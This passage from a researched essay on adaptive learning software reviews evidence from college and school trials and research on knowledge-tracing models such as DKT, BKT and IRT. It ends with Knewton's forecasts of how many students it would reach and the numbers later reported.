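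The other project, Pathways, did best on both measures, with an effect of 0.92 SD and more students finishing. It used software for practice problems, without mastery learning. The colleges also shortened the remedial sequence so that students could earn a college math credit within a year, and worked on students' confidence and persistence. The project's results therefore owed much to changes outside the software.

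The average effect on completion also depended on Pathways. It was 0.37 SD with the project included and close to zero without it. Of 94 uses of courseware with completion data, 17 significantly raised completion, 22 significantly lowered it, and 55 had no effect. Means and her co-authors concluded that the foundation had been "overly optimistic" about how much technology from around 2010 could improve completion by itself.

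In the review, courses with adaptive software did show larger learning gains than courses with other software. But adaptive software usually came in a package with self-pacing, online practice and a redesigned math course, and there were too few cases to separate their effects. Most of the data came from the developers and the colleges themselves. Only 17 of the 62 estimates for learning were statistically corrected for differences between the groups at the start, and the uncorrected estimates were significantly larger. That suggests that stronger students account for part of the 0.47.

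Means had told The Hechinger Report that better products had come out since 2013. The foundation's next program brought back many of the same vendors to make digital courses for disadvantaged students. SRI evaluated that program too, and *Next Generation Courseware Challenge Evaluation* (House, Means and colleagues, 2018) reported "positive educational impacts". This finding is more favorable than the one for the 14 colleges, but SRI's summary gives no effect size, so it doesn't show how much the products had improved.

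### Statistics in Maryland

The most detailed college study came from Maryland, where public colleges tried the same adaptive statistics course in 2017–18. According to Ithaka S+R, which led the project, students used Acrobatiq courseware developed from an online course built at Carnegie Mellon, and instructors received training. The project also urged instructors to "flip" their classes, so that students studied new material in the software before class and used class time for problems and discussion.

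The Urban Institute, a research organization, evaluated the results at nine colleges with 45 instructors and 3,808 students. It compared sections that used the package with ordinary sections running at the same time. The same instructor taught both sections in 60 percent of the matched pairs in the fall and 74 percent in the spring, which reduces the chance that a better teacher explains the difference.

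Students using the package scored 0.075 SD higher on a set of common exam questions, enough to move a median student to the 53rd percentile. At the four-year colleges the gain was 0.112 SD, and students using the package were also about four percentage points more likely to earn a C or better. At the two-year colleges the package had no significant effect on any academic measure, and students using it were less satisfied with the course. In SRI's earlier results, by contrast, two-year colleges had looked like the better setting.

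Results also varied widely around the average, even among colleges with the same courseware. Students at one two-year college scored 0.357 SD above the comparison group, while those at another scored 0.387 SD below it.

Part of the trouble was practical. The original course was too long for one semester, so the project's staff removed some modules, but the remaining lessons and quizzes still referred to the missing material, which confused students. Some community college instructors were hired only a few days before the semester began. The project wrote a much fuller guide for instructors and tried again in the fall of 2018, with 1,256 students at five colleges. The four-year colleges again had better pass rates, but the two-year colleges did not.

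### Arizona State's pass rates

Knewton advertised its results in remedial math at Arizona State University, where its own case study reports that the pass rate rose from 64 to 75 percent and withdrawals fell from 16 to 7 percent. There was no control group, and the results are weaker evidence for the software than they seem.

If both percentages refer to everyone who enrolled, 20 percent of students stayed and failed before the change and 18 percent did so afterward. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from fewer students dropping out. That is a worthwhile gain, but it may have more to do with how the university ran the course than with what the software taught. Students worked "with an instructor's guidance", and Campus Technology's *Arizona State Tries Adaptive Software for Basic Math Courses* (2011) reported before the launch that the program would include both in-person and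 online tutoring.

Arizona State University introduced adaptive software in three math courses in 2011, and Knewton advertised the results of one. The university's *Math Transformation Plans* gives the share of enrolled students who earned a C or better in each course before and after the change.

| Course | Fall 2009 | Spring 2010 | Fall 2012 | Spring 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial math | 69% | 52% | 83% | 69% |
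| College Algebra | 69% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| College Mathematics | 82% | 71% | 83% | 79% |

Results improved a great deal in the remedial course and a little in College Mathematics, but got worse in College Algebra, the hardest of the three. The university's document does not name the supplier of this early software, though Campus Technology had reported a plan to use Knewton's product in remedial and college-level courses.

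The fall in College Algebra, like the rise in remedial math, is hard to attribute to the software alone. When the university introduced the software, it also doubled the average class to 100 students, gave every section the same content, stopped instructors from grading on a curve, and required students to master each lesson. Some of these changes made it harder to pass. Holding results steady in classes twice as large would save money, and the university counts it as a success.

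In 2016 Arizona State moved College Algebra to ALEKS, and the new vendor published its own success story. McGraw-Hill's *How Arizona State University Increased its College Algebra Pass Rate* reports that single-semester completion rose from 62 percent to 67 percent in fall 2016 and 74 percent in fall 2017. But the course's success rate had been 69 percent in fall 2009, before any adaptive software, so seven of the 12 points only returned the course to its earlier level. The later figure is more impressive because the university had also abolished its remedial course and sent those students straight into college-level math. It had also let students take a second semester to finish. Counting those who did, the university puts success in fall 2016 at 79 percent.

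The University System of Georgia's *Knewton Adaptive Learning Platform* reports that 31 percent of students in the Knewton sections of one math course earned an A, compared with 16 percent in other sections, where the withdrawal rate was three times as high. This design is better than Arizona State's because it has other sections for comparison, but grades are a poor measure unless the same people mark the same exam.

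### Randomized trials in schools

Trials in schools were more rigorous than those in colleges. The largest tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the Carnegie Learning course whose software follows each step of a student's work. The US Department of Education gave the RAND Corporation, a research organization, about $6 million for the trial. RAND recruited 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, matched similar schools, and then randomly assigned them either to use Cognitive Tutor or to keep their existing algebra course. Nearly 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students took part over two years, with a new group each year.

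Schools received only the support an ordinary customer would get. According to What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), teachers had four days of training, and the recommended week was two days with the software and three days of teacher-led lessons. The trial therefore tested a whole curriculum, including textbooks, against other curricula.

*The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) reports that the effect of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I in high schools was −0.10 SD in the first year and 0.22 SD in the second, each with a margin of error of about 0.2. In middle schools the effect was −0.03 SD in the first year and 0.19 SD in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The trial summary in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* calls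 the second-year gain in high schools statistically significant. The What Works Clearinghouse gave the trial's design its top rating but, applying its own standards, does not call the gain significant. The gain is close to the threshold for significance and is probably real, but it is small.

Steve Ritter, Carnegie Learning's chief scientist, equated the gain of 8 percentile points with a doubling of the math that a student learns in a year of high school, according to Education Week (2013). Both descriptions can be true, but only because the average high school student's score on such tests rises by about the same amount, 0.2 SD, in a year. The doubling therefore reflects how slowly those scores normally rise as much as it reflects the software's effect.

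The second-year gain is harder to explain because students used the software less that year than in the first. Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined the software's logs for 4,460 students in 18 high schools. The median student spent 33 hours on the software in the first year, when the course had no measurable benefit, and 24 hours in the second. The median number of problems solved fell from 309 to 228. Two 45-minute sessions a week over a 36-week school year would come to 54 hours.

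Teachers and schools also followed the program's design less closely in the second year. Several schools asked for customized sequences of topics to fit state standards or testing schedules. Teachers more often moved students to a new section before the software judged that they had mastered the old one. Under Cognitive Tutor's theory of learning, moving students early should do harm, and Israni and colleagues estimate that it lowered their test scores, though by very different amounts in different classrooms.

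Sales and Pane studied cases in which the software itself promoted students who had run out of problems in a section without mastering it. In the second year, high school students mastered 82 percent of the sections they completed. Students who were promoted without mastery more often may have benefited most from the course, though the researchers could not say whether promotion was the reason.

In the year when the algebra course worked, students used the software less and teachers overrode it more. One explanation is that teachers had learned how to fit the program into their lessons. Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may have directed its use toward the students who stood to gain most. K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, reported that teachers using the course did more group work, and that RAND could not tell whether the software or the program as a whole had raised scores.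 The difference between the two years' results may also be partly due to chance, because their margins of error overlap slightly.

A trial in Maine tested ASSISTments, a much more modest tool that is free, supports math homework online and does not try to replace the rest of the course. *How big is that?* (Roschelle, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) reports that, at the end of the year, students in schools using ASSISTments scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized math test than students in comparison schools, which kept their existing homework practices. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials. This is firmer evidence than the algebra trial produced.

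### The effects side by side

| Study | Design and sample | Compared with | Result | Teacher's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarnall and colleagues, 14 colleges | Quasi-experiments; over 19,500 students | Lecture, online or blended courses | Null for completion and most grades; small gain on seven common tests | Taught alongside the software in most courses |
| Means and colleagues, earlier Gates projects | Pooled results from 62 uses, 17 with statistical controls | Mostly ordinary versions of the courses | Large claimed effect: 0.47 SD; four of six projects near zero | In the room for about 85% of the courseware |
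| Ithaka S+R, Maryland statistics | Matched sections; 3,808 students | Ordinary sections | Small: 0.075 SD overall; null at two-year colleges | Led class, ideally "flipped" |
| Eau and colleagues, economics | Nine sections assigned at random; 1,330 enrolled | Same platform without adaptivity | Small: 0.16 SD | Same instructor in all sections |
| Knewton, Arizona State | Before and after; over 2,000 students | Earlier years | Large claimed effect: pass rate up 11 points | Guided students through the course |
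| Sales and Pane, Cognitive Tutor, high schools | 73 schools assigned at random; nearly 18,700 students | Existing algebra courses | Null in year one (−0.10 SD); small in year two (0.22 SD) | Led three days in five |
| Sales and Pane, Cognitive Tutor, middle schools | 74 schools assigned at random; 6,800 students | Existing algebra courses | Null in both years (−0.03 and 0.19 SD) | Led three days in five |
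| Roschelle and colleagues, ASSISTments | Trial in Maine schools | Existing homework | Small: 0.18 SD | Taught the class; software supported homework |

The two large claims come from the weakest designs. Where researchers compared similar groups and measured learning on a common test, the positive results with a stated size ranged from about 0.08 to 0.22 SD. Large human tutoring programs achieve roughly the same gains on standardized tests, and software may cost less per student. But these gains are only around a tenth of the effect that developers had hoped to match.

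### How much depended on the teacher

Means said that every piece of learning software she had studied worked in some places and not in others. When she looked into why, she found instructors and students using it very differently. Results were better when instructors used the same terms as the software, looked at its reports, and spent class time on the points students had found hard. Some instructors told students to log in and never checked whether they did.

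The Maryland study partly fits this account. In spring 2018, 82 percent of instructors at four-year colleges said they had fully flipped their classes, compared with 32 percent at two-year colleges, and only the four-year colleges saw gains. But nearly half of the instructors at two-year colleges consulted the software's reports on students at least weekly, compared with 12 percent at four-year colleges. The colleges' students also differed, so the study can't show that flipping caused the gains.

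In SRI's 2014 review, blended courses in which students spent at least half their learning time online did better than those with less online time, so the evidence doesn't show that more time with a teacher is always better. The successful projects all took a great deal of work by people, including redesigning the course. Pathways put so much effort into supporting its colleges that it had to limit how many could join. In another Gates program, new courseware improved results on the campuses that received the grants but had no effect on campuses that adopted it afterward. A later analysis of more than 20 products, listed in SRI's *Digital learning publications*, suggests that making school software both effective and widely used can be difficult.

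None of these trials compared students who had only software with students who had a teacher. Even the fully online courses in SRI's study ran inside colleges, with instructors and grades. The closest to a course without a teacher was Arizona State's free online version of College Algebra, which used ALEKS and was open to anyone. In its first year more than 50,000 people signed up, about 10,000 did a meaningful amount of work, and a little over 500 finished, having mastered more than 90 percent of the material. That is about 1 percent of those who signed up and 5 percent of those who engaged, similar to the completion rates of MOOCs without adaptive software. As with those MOOCs, many people probably never meant to finish. Those who finished had some human help, since an instructor led the course and undergraduate coaches made videos to answer students' questions.

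## 2015 to 2026: did more data make better models of students?

Believers in data could reasonably respond to the small gains in the trials by pointing out that Knewton and its rivals estimated students' knowledge with formulas that had only a few numbers for each skill or question. A far more flexible model, trained on far more answers, might predict students' performance better and so teach them better. Since 2015 researchers have tested many times whether such models predict better, but much less often whether they teach better.

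### Deep knowledge tracing

In *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), Piech, Spencer and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict students' next answers. Their method, deep knowledge tracing (DKT), does not need an expert to match exercises to skills.

Their largest data set came from Khan Academy's eighth-grade mathematics, which had 69 types of exercise. Each answer enters the network as a list of 138 numbers, one for every combination of exercise type and result. All of them are zero except the one for what just happened, such as "graphing lines, wrong". The network combines this list with its hidden state, 200 numbers carried over from the previous step:

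h(t) = tanh(W₁x(t) + W₂h(t−1) + b₁)

y(t) = σ(W₃h(t) + b₂)

Here x(t) is the list for the latest answer, h(t) is the new hidden state, and y(t) gives the probability that the student will get each of the 69 types of exercise right next time. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are lists of constants. The functions tanh and σ keep each result within a fixed range, 0 to 1 for σ. Training adjusts the weights and constants to bring the probabilities closer to what students did. The published results come from a more complex version whose units can hold a value over many steps.

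Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) keeps a separate record for each skill, so a student's answers on intercepts cannot change its forecast for graphing. In DKT every answer can affect every forecast. The gain in the prediction score AUC looked enormous:

| Data | Students | Answers | BKT | Best earlier result | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 47,495 | 1.4 million | 0.68 | none | 0.85 |
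| ASSISTments, 2009–10 | 15,931 | 526,000 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Records from ASSISTments, the homework tool in the Maine trial, were the field's standard benchmark. A method that used each exercise's average success rate scored 0.62 on them. Years of research had raised the score to 0.69, and the network raised it to 0.86.

The network also seemed to learn the structure of the subject. Piech and colleagues measured how much a right answer on one exercise raised the forecast for another, and these links sorted the Khan exercises into sensible groups. In simulated data, the links recovered all five hidden concepts perfectly. Experts had done this sorting by hand for Knewton and Cognitive Tutor.

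The paper cited the two-sigma figure and suggested that machine learning could bring "high quality personalized teaching to anyone in the world for free". It also proposed that continuous assessment would make formal tests unnecessary. Knewton had made a similar claim about the SAT.

### A quarter of the rows were repeats

Wilson and colleagues at Knewton checked the result the next year. Some ASSISTments exercises need two skills, for example fractions and area, and the data file records a student's single answer to them on two rows, one for each skill. A network working through the rows in order receives the result on the first row before it has to predict the same result on the second. Wilson and colleagues found that these repeats made up about 25 percent of the rows. BKT did not have this advantage, because it normally splits the data by skill, which sends the two rows to different models.

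Wilson and colleagues reproduced the score of 0.86 with the repeats left in, but the network's advantage over item response theory (IRT) disappeared when they removed the repeats. Knewton's software relied on IRT, so the company had an interest in this outcome. The finding is still hard to dispute, because the researchers published their code and could make the advantage appear or disappear by changing the data.

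They then compared the methods on two larger datasets, one with 3.7 million steps from Cognitive Tutor and the other with about a million answers from Knewton's own products. IRT models matched or beat the network on both. The best model overall was a version of IRT that used known groups of questions. If a program generates many questions from the template "What is x + y?", this version treats them as similar in difficulty, so it can use answers to the rest of the group to help estimate the difficulty of a question with few answers.

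On the two larger datasets, the network used broad concept labels while IRT used individual questions, because training the network on tens of thousands of separate questions took too much memory and time. The result is therefore better evidence of which method was practical in 2016 than of which would perform better with the same input. Still, a company that had boasted of having more data about its users than any other found that the simpler method worked at least as well.

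### What the network had picked up

Khajah and colleagues asked what regularities DKT could use and classic BKT could not. They proposed four:

- A student's recent answers say more about the next one than old answers do, perhaps because attention comes and goes.
- The order in which students practice different skills affects how well they learn.
- Some skills resemble each other, so progress on one predicts progress on another.
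- Some students are stronger across the board. In the ASSISTments data, the correlation between students' accuracy on earlier skills and on the next one was 0.39.

They then added three old ideas from the research literature to BKT. The first was a chance of forgetting. If a student has a 0.05 probability of forgetting a skill at each exercise, the chance that she still has it after ten exercises on other topics is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. In classic BKT, it would still be 1. The second was an ability level for each student, which changes her chances of guessing and slipping. The third was a procedure that groups exercises into skills automatically.

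| Data | BKT with all three additions | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average the two were level. For a course with 50 skills, classic BKT has 200 parameters and DKT has about 250,000.

Khajah and colleagues also found that the 2015 comparison had probably scored the two methods differently. Pooling predictions into a single AUC gives a model credit for ranking easy skills above hard ones, while averaging a separate AUC for each skill does not. When classic BKT was scored the same way as the network, its AUC on ASSISTments rose from 0.67 to 0.73. The scoring change accounted for about 32 percent of the reported gap, and adding forgetting closed another 51 percent. They used the 2015 paper's split of the data, so their ASSISTments figures probably include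 the repeated rows too. The other three datasets don't have that problem, and the difference there was never more than 0.05 in either direction.

Their explanation is that deep learning is good at finding structure in raw data. No single pixel in a picture means anything, so a network has to build up edges, shapes and objects in layers. A student's record is already made of units that mean something to a person, such as exercises, skills, and right or wrong answers, so there may be little left for the layers to discover.

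Khajah and colleagues also credited DKT with reaching its scores without anyone analyzing the subject matter, while the improved BKT took expertise and a separate fix for each weakness. They could not test the Khan Academy result because the company refused them the data, so the original paper was still the only evidence for the larger of the two 2015 comparisons.

### When more data helped

Gervet, Schneider and colleagues ran the fullest comparison in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020), using nine real data sets. They compared neural networks with logistic regression, which adds up a few quantities and converts the total into a probability. Their best regression model used the student's ability, the question's difficulty, and counts of the student's earlier right and wrong answers, both overall and on the skills the question tests.

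Logistic regression came first on four sets and DKT on five. On the 2009–10 ASSISTments benchmark, where DKT had started with 0.86, it now scored about 0.76 and logistic regression 0.77. The five sets where DKT won were these:

| Data | Answers | Logistic regression | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| College engineering | 189,297 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| ASSISTments, 2015 | 658,887 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| ASSISTments, 2017 | 934,638 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
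| ASSISTments, 2012–13 | 2.7 million | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| Squirrel AI | 6.0 million | 0.765 | 0.772 |

The last set, from a Chinese tutoring company, allowed the most direct test of the claim about data. Gervet and colleagues trained both methods on larger and larger portions of it. Logistic regression led until about a million answers, when DKT overtook it. More data did make the flexible model better, as its supporters had expected, but with six million answers from 24,500 students, its lead was 0.007.

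The total number of answers also did not reliably predict which method would be most accurate. DKT did well on the small engineering course and badly on a Cognitive Tutor set almost ten times as large, because that set spread its answers over 129,263 different items, typically with only four students for each. A network needs many students working on the same items. More answers from each student did not make up for this. On the Spanish data, which had thousands of answers per student, DKT stopped improving after about a thousand.

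DKT had its largest lead on the 2017 set because that set recorded every attempt at a question, while the others recorded only the first. When Gervet and colleagues kept only first attempts, the lead shrank from 0.056 to 0.016. Simple counts leave out the exact order of recent events, such as a wrong answer followed by a retry, but a network can learn from it.

Having experts sort questions into skills added little to the accuracy of predictions on most of the data sets, which supported the original hope. A developer who only wants forecasts could probably skip much of that work, but teachers still need the names of the skills to see where a student is weak.

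More elaborate networks added little after that. SAKT, a model built on attention, the mechanism behind modern language models, had a published AUC of 0.85 on the 2015 ASSISTments data, but Gervet and colleagues got 0.73 with it, no better than DKT. Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas reimplemented several networks in *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) and found that they generally beat older models, "but not necessarily by much and not always". A shared testing library, *pyKT* (2022), tested DKT and nine later networks with the same procedure. On the 2015 ASSISTments data, DKT scored 0.727 and the best later network scored 0.729. On two other datasets, the best gains over DKT were 0.009 and 0.019.

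Simpler models also kept catching up. In *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, Pavlik and Eglington used a program to search dozens of possible features for a logistic regression. These models beat DKT and SAKT on all three of their data sets, usually with a tiny fraction of the parameters. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, Vie and Kashima (2023) showed why the two kinds of model perform so similarly. DKT's hidden state acts as a student's ability, spread over many dimensions and changing with time, and its output layer acts as a set of question difficulties. Replacing that output layer with a simpler one improved predictions.

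The scores may have stopped rising because the records contained little more useful information. A list of right and wrong answers leaves out whether a student slept badly, got help from a brother, or lost interest, and no model can recover that. Ten different networks scored within a few hundredths of each other on the same data, as one would expect if the data were the limit.

It is also unclear how much a better AUC score helps students. Pavlik and Eglington argue that going from 0.85 to 0.88 might change nothing for a student, because both models would often recommend the same practice. AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A model that predicts 0.95 for students whose true probability is 0.80, and 0.90 for students whose true probability is 0.70, ranks them perfectly, but a program that moves students on at 0.95 would move the first group on too soon.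 Gervet and colleagues found errors of this kind, some severe, in the best models on several data sets.

### Can language models predict a student's answer?

Unlike DKT, a language model, the technology behind chatbots, can process the question itself. It has also trained on far more text than any tutoring company has collected in student answers. If general text on that scale could replace data about students, a language model might predict their answers without special training.

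Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, tested this on data from an online learning platform. The specialized models trained on 512,000 answers, and all the models predicted whether 64,000 answers by 1,600 other students were right. A program that always predicted "right" would be correct 66.5 percent of the time.

| Model | Type | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
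| Network with encoded question text | Specialized | 72.8% |
| SAKT | Specialized | 72.7% |
| DKT | Specialized | 71.8% |
| Llama 1B, after further training on student answers | Language model | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Language model | 66.5% |
| Always "right" | Fixed rule | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Language model | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model | 58.6% |
| Llama 1B | Language model | 33.5% |

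The specialized networks have fewer than a million parameters, while the language models have billions. Making 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 students would cost under $2 with a specialized network and between about $1,200 and $24,700 with a language model. The researchers, most of whom worked for the learning company Eedi, built the network at the top of the table themselves. It used question text but scored only a tenth of a percentage point higher than SAKT, which had only question numbers.

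The language models here were small, and most were a year or more old. The lowest score was also partly due to answers that weren't in the required form, which the researchers counted as wrong predictions. After further training on student answers, that model's score rose from 33.5 to 71.0 percent. This suggests it had lacked examples of students' behavior more than mathematical ability.

In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) used larger models and much richer records. They released 1.7 million ASSISTments answers by 5,000 students, with the full text of each question and what the student wrote. Four open-weight language models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, given no further training, predicted whether students would answer correctly with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56. Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 made essentially no difference.

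The way the researchers picked the test questions explains part of this result, so it is not decisive evidence against more data. From each run of ten problems, they took the student's first right answer and first wrong one, where both existed. Strong and weak students therefore have nearly the same share of right answers in the test, so a student's general ability, the most useful thing a long history reveals, predicts very little. The researchers did not run DKT or IRT on the same test, so we don't know how far these scores are below a specialized model's.

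Two other findings depend less on the sampling. The language models predicted success too often. Llama 3.3 correctly predicted 85 percent of the successes but only 13 percent of the failures, so a tutor that relied on it would miss most of the students who needed help. And when students answered incorrectly, the models predicted the actual answer at most 13.5 percent of the time. They were better at judging the difficulty of questions, picking the harder of two in 64 to 69 percent of cases. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then ran specialized models on the same records. The accuracy of these models varied with the type of problem and with how much a student had practiced, which a single average score hides.

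Further training does not always close the gap. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a widely used language model to predict students' answers, which took nearly 198 hours of computing. The model improved by about 8 percent but remained 6 percent below DKT, which had an AUC of 0.83. Its errors were largest early in a student's history, and its estimates of a skill sometimes moved in the wrong direction after an answer. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that language models alone are unlikely to match the learning gains of intelligent tutoring systems, but a study of predictions can't establish that, because a tutor may teach well with only a rough idea of what the student knows.

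None of the 2026 results comes from that year's strongest models, which might do better. On the evidence so far, data about students has helped more with this task than the scale of general-purpose models.

### From predicting answers to choosing lessons

Piech and colleagues had also used DKT to plan lessons. The trained network can predict a student's knowledge after each possible next exercise, and a program can use these predictions to look several exercises ahead and pick the best sequence. On five ASSISTments skills, the planned sequences reached higher predicted knowledge in fewer exercises. Practicing one skill at a time also did notably better than mixing the skills.

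Piech and colleagues used the same network to choose the sequences and to evaluate them, and no student ever followed one. The predicted advantage of practicing one skill at a time is especially suspect, because the psychological experiments that Khajah and colleagues cite found that mixing skills works better. Khajah and colleagues also point out that students in this data set normally worked on one skill and then moved to the next, so the network had few records of mixed practice from which to forecast its effects. Piech and colleagues planned a controlled experiment on Khan Academy's site to find out whether real students would benefit.

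Such experiments exist for other methods, and many use reinforcement learning, in which software chooses an action, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its rule for choosing to earn more. In teaching, the action is the next exercise and the reward might be a test result. *Where's the Reward?*, a 2019 review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, examined studies that compared such rules with other ways of ordering lessons. In 21 of 36 studies, at least one learned rule beat every alternative.

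That is a good record, but the successes were concentrated in memorizing pairs, such as foreign words and their meanings. Psychologists have well-tested models of how people forget such pairs, each pair is largely independent of the others, and a quick quiz shows whether the student remembers. The software mainly has to time the reviews. The learned rules had the least success in subjects where each topic builds on earlier ones, such as algebra, and Knewton had promised this kind of sequencing. Doroudi and his co-authors concluded that reinforcement learning worked best when researchers constrained it with theories from psychology and the learning sciences.

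A school experiment from 2014 is an example of the successful kind. Robert Lindsey and Michael Mozer, who also worked on the BKT comparison, developed review software with colleagues for a middle-school Spanish course. The software chose what each student should review by combining estimates of the student's strengths with a theory of memory, which supplied much of what the data could not. On an exam after the semester ended, students retained material 10 percent better when they had reviewed it on the personal schedule than when they had used a single spaced schedule for everyone.

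Researchers have also tried to learn teaching rules from old records, without new experiments. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (2026), Girard, Minn and colleagues did this with four datasets, the largest covering 100,000 students. They first estimated how the existing software had assigned difficulty to students of each ability. To estimate how a new rule would have performed, they then gave extra weight to cases where the software had happened to make the same choice as that rule. By this estimate, their new rules did better than the old software on all four datasets, and they took seconds to compute.

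The score was not learning, though. Girard and colleagues, who say so plainly, reward a rule with zero for a wrong answer and with the difficulty of the question for a right one, counted from the easiest question in the set. Under the simple IRT formula, the expected reward for a student of ability x on a question of difficulty a is

(a − a_min) × σ(x − a)

where a_min is the difficulty of the easiest question. This favors the hardest question that a student still has a fair chance of answering, which is a sensible aim. But the best choice depends on a_min. For a student of ability 0, the formula recommends questions she has a 73 percent chance of getting right on Pix, the set with 100,000 students, and a 47 percent chance on the 2015 ASSISTments set. The student is the same in both cases, and only the easiest question in the collection has changed. Choosing the right reward is a question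 about how people learn, and the records don't answer it.

Girard and colleagues avoided using simulated students because rules that work well on simulated students may fail with real ones. *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* likewise concludes that deep models need further refinement before they can guide real students.

### One prompt for everyone

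The largest experiment on personalization tested short writing exercises, a simpler change than reordering lessons. René Kizilcec, Justin Reich and colleagues reported it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. About a quarter of a million students took part over two and a half years, in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. At the start of a course, some randomly chosen students planned when and where they would study, and others wrote about how the course connected with their values. Earlier, smaller experiments had found that such exercises helped considerably.

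At this scale the average benefit shrank to about a tenth of what those experiments had suggested. Planning prompts raised activity in the first few weeks but did not raise completion. Prompts about values helped students in poorer countries, but only in courses where those students otherwise finished less often than students in richer countries.

The prompts helped some students and not others, so Kizilcec and colleagues used current machine learning methods to learn which student should get which prompt. They found minimal evidence that the resulting assignments worked. The methods were also poor at forecasting which courses would have a gap between students from richer and poorer countries. Even with data from a quarter of a million randomized students, a designer therefore had little reason to prefer machine-chosen prompts to one prompt for everyone.

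This evidence is stronger than anything from tutoring records because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, which avoids the bias that arises when software has already sorted the students. However, it covers only brief exercises, and lessons can vary more in how well they suit different students.

### Do students learn at different speeds?

Personalization has more to offer if students differ in how they learn than if they differ mainly in what they already know. Kenneth Koedinger, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who had warned Knewton about optimizing for the wrong thing, examined these differences with Paulo Carvalho and two other colleagues in a 2023 article, *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. It used 1.3 million observations from 27 data sets, covering mathematics, science and language from elementary school to college.

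For each student, the researchers estimated a starting level and a learning rate, which is the improvement from each chance to practice a skill. Starting levels differed widely, with students in the lower half getting about 55 percent right before practice and those in the upper half about 75 percent. Learning rates hardly varied, and a typical student gained about 0.1 in log odds per attempt, or roughly 2.5 percentage points.

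If the target is 80 percent, then at 0.1 per attempt the typical student in the lower half needs about 12 attempts and the typical student in the upper half about 3. Software that keeps giving problems until a student reaches mastery already handles this difference. If the finding holds, most of the benefit of adapting to the individual comes from giving each student the right amount of practice. A model as simple as BKT can estimate that amount, so a network with 250,000 parameters would add little.

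The study may understate how much students differ in learning rate. It counts attempts, not minutes, so a student who takes three times as long over each problem can have the same learning rate as a quick one. All the data come from software that gives feedback on errors, and students may differ more when they have only a lecture or a textbook. Students who gave up contribute few attempts. The statistical method also pulls a student's estimate toward the average when there is little data on that student, which makes students look more alike than they are.

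Koedinger had co-written an earlier paper that points to a different conclusion. In 2013 he, Michael Yudelson and Geoffrey Gordon fitted BKT with separate parameters for each student and found that individual learning rates improved predictions more than individual starting levels did. BKT's learning rate is the chance of jumping from not knowing a skill to knowing it, while the 2023 study measures a gradual rise. A student who starts close to mastery may therefore look like a fast learner in BKT and an average one in the later model.

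## 2013 to 2026: what became of the companies

A bankruptcy or a rising share price is weak evidence of how well a company's software teaches. A company whose software works can still fail because it sets the wrong price, depends on one partner or sells to customers who take years to decide, and a company can prosper while its customers learn little.

### Knewton and the publishers

Knewton began in 2008 by selling test preparation to students, then turned to licensing its engine to publishers, of which Pearson was the first and most visible. In October 2011 Pearson and the venture capital firm Founders Fund led a $33 million investment in Knewton that valued the company at more than $150 million, according to Time.

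Fortune's *The race for education tech heats up* (2011) reports that, under the license, Pearson's nearly 9 million online college students would work within Knewton's system, and Knewton would receive a share of the proceeds based on the number of students. Ferreira called Pearson "a network effect wrapped up in a bow", since a product with a network effect becomes more valuable as more people use it.

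Knewton's software reached students through the arrangement, but Pearson owned the courses and sold them to colleges. Pearson could therefore replace Knewton's engine while colleges kept the same publisher, price and textbook.

Ferreira's forecast that Knewton would reach close to 10 million students in 2013 through Pearson alone was one of his few that could be checked. The table lists it with later figures. The 2014 figure comes from NationSwell's *Will Bringing Big Data Into the Classroom Help Students Learn Better?*, the 2016 figure from EdSurge's *Jose Ferreira Steps Down as Knewton CEO, Eyes Next Education Startup* (2016), and the last from a press release, *Wiley Signs Agreement to Purchase the Assets of Knewton* (2019).

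| Date of statement | Forecast | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Close to 10 million in 2013 | 125,000 to 180,000 |
| A few months later | More than 5 million by the end of 2013, 15 million a year after that | 500,000 by the end of 2012 |
| By 2014 | Up to 10 million by the end of 2014 | 3 million |
| September 2015 | | Almost 10 million since 2008 |
| December 2016 | | Over 13 million since 2008 |
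| May 2019 | | More than 15 million since 2008 |

Knewton reached 10 million students about two years late, and only by counting everyone who had ever used its software, including those who took a single course in 2013. The total rose by only about 2 million between December 2016 and May 2019, or less than a million a year.

A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the small learning gains in the trials, though. Knewton's customers had produced far more than the million or so answers at which Gervet and colleagues found that a neural network began to outperform other models.

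### Pearson builds its own

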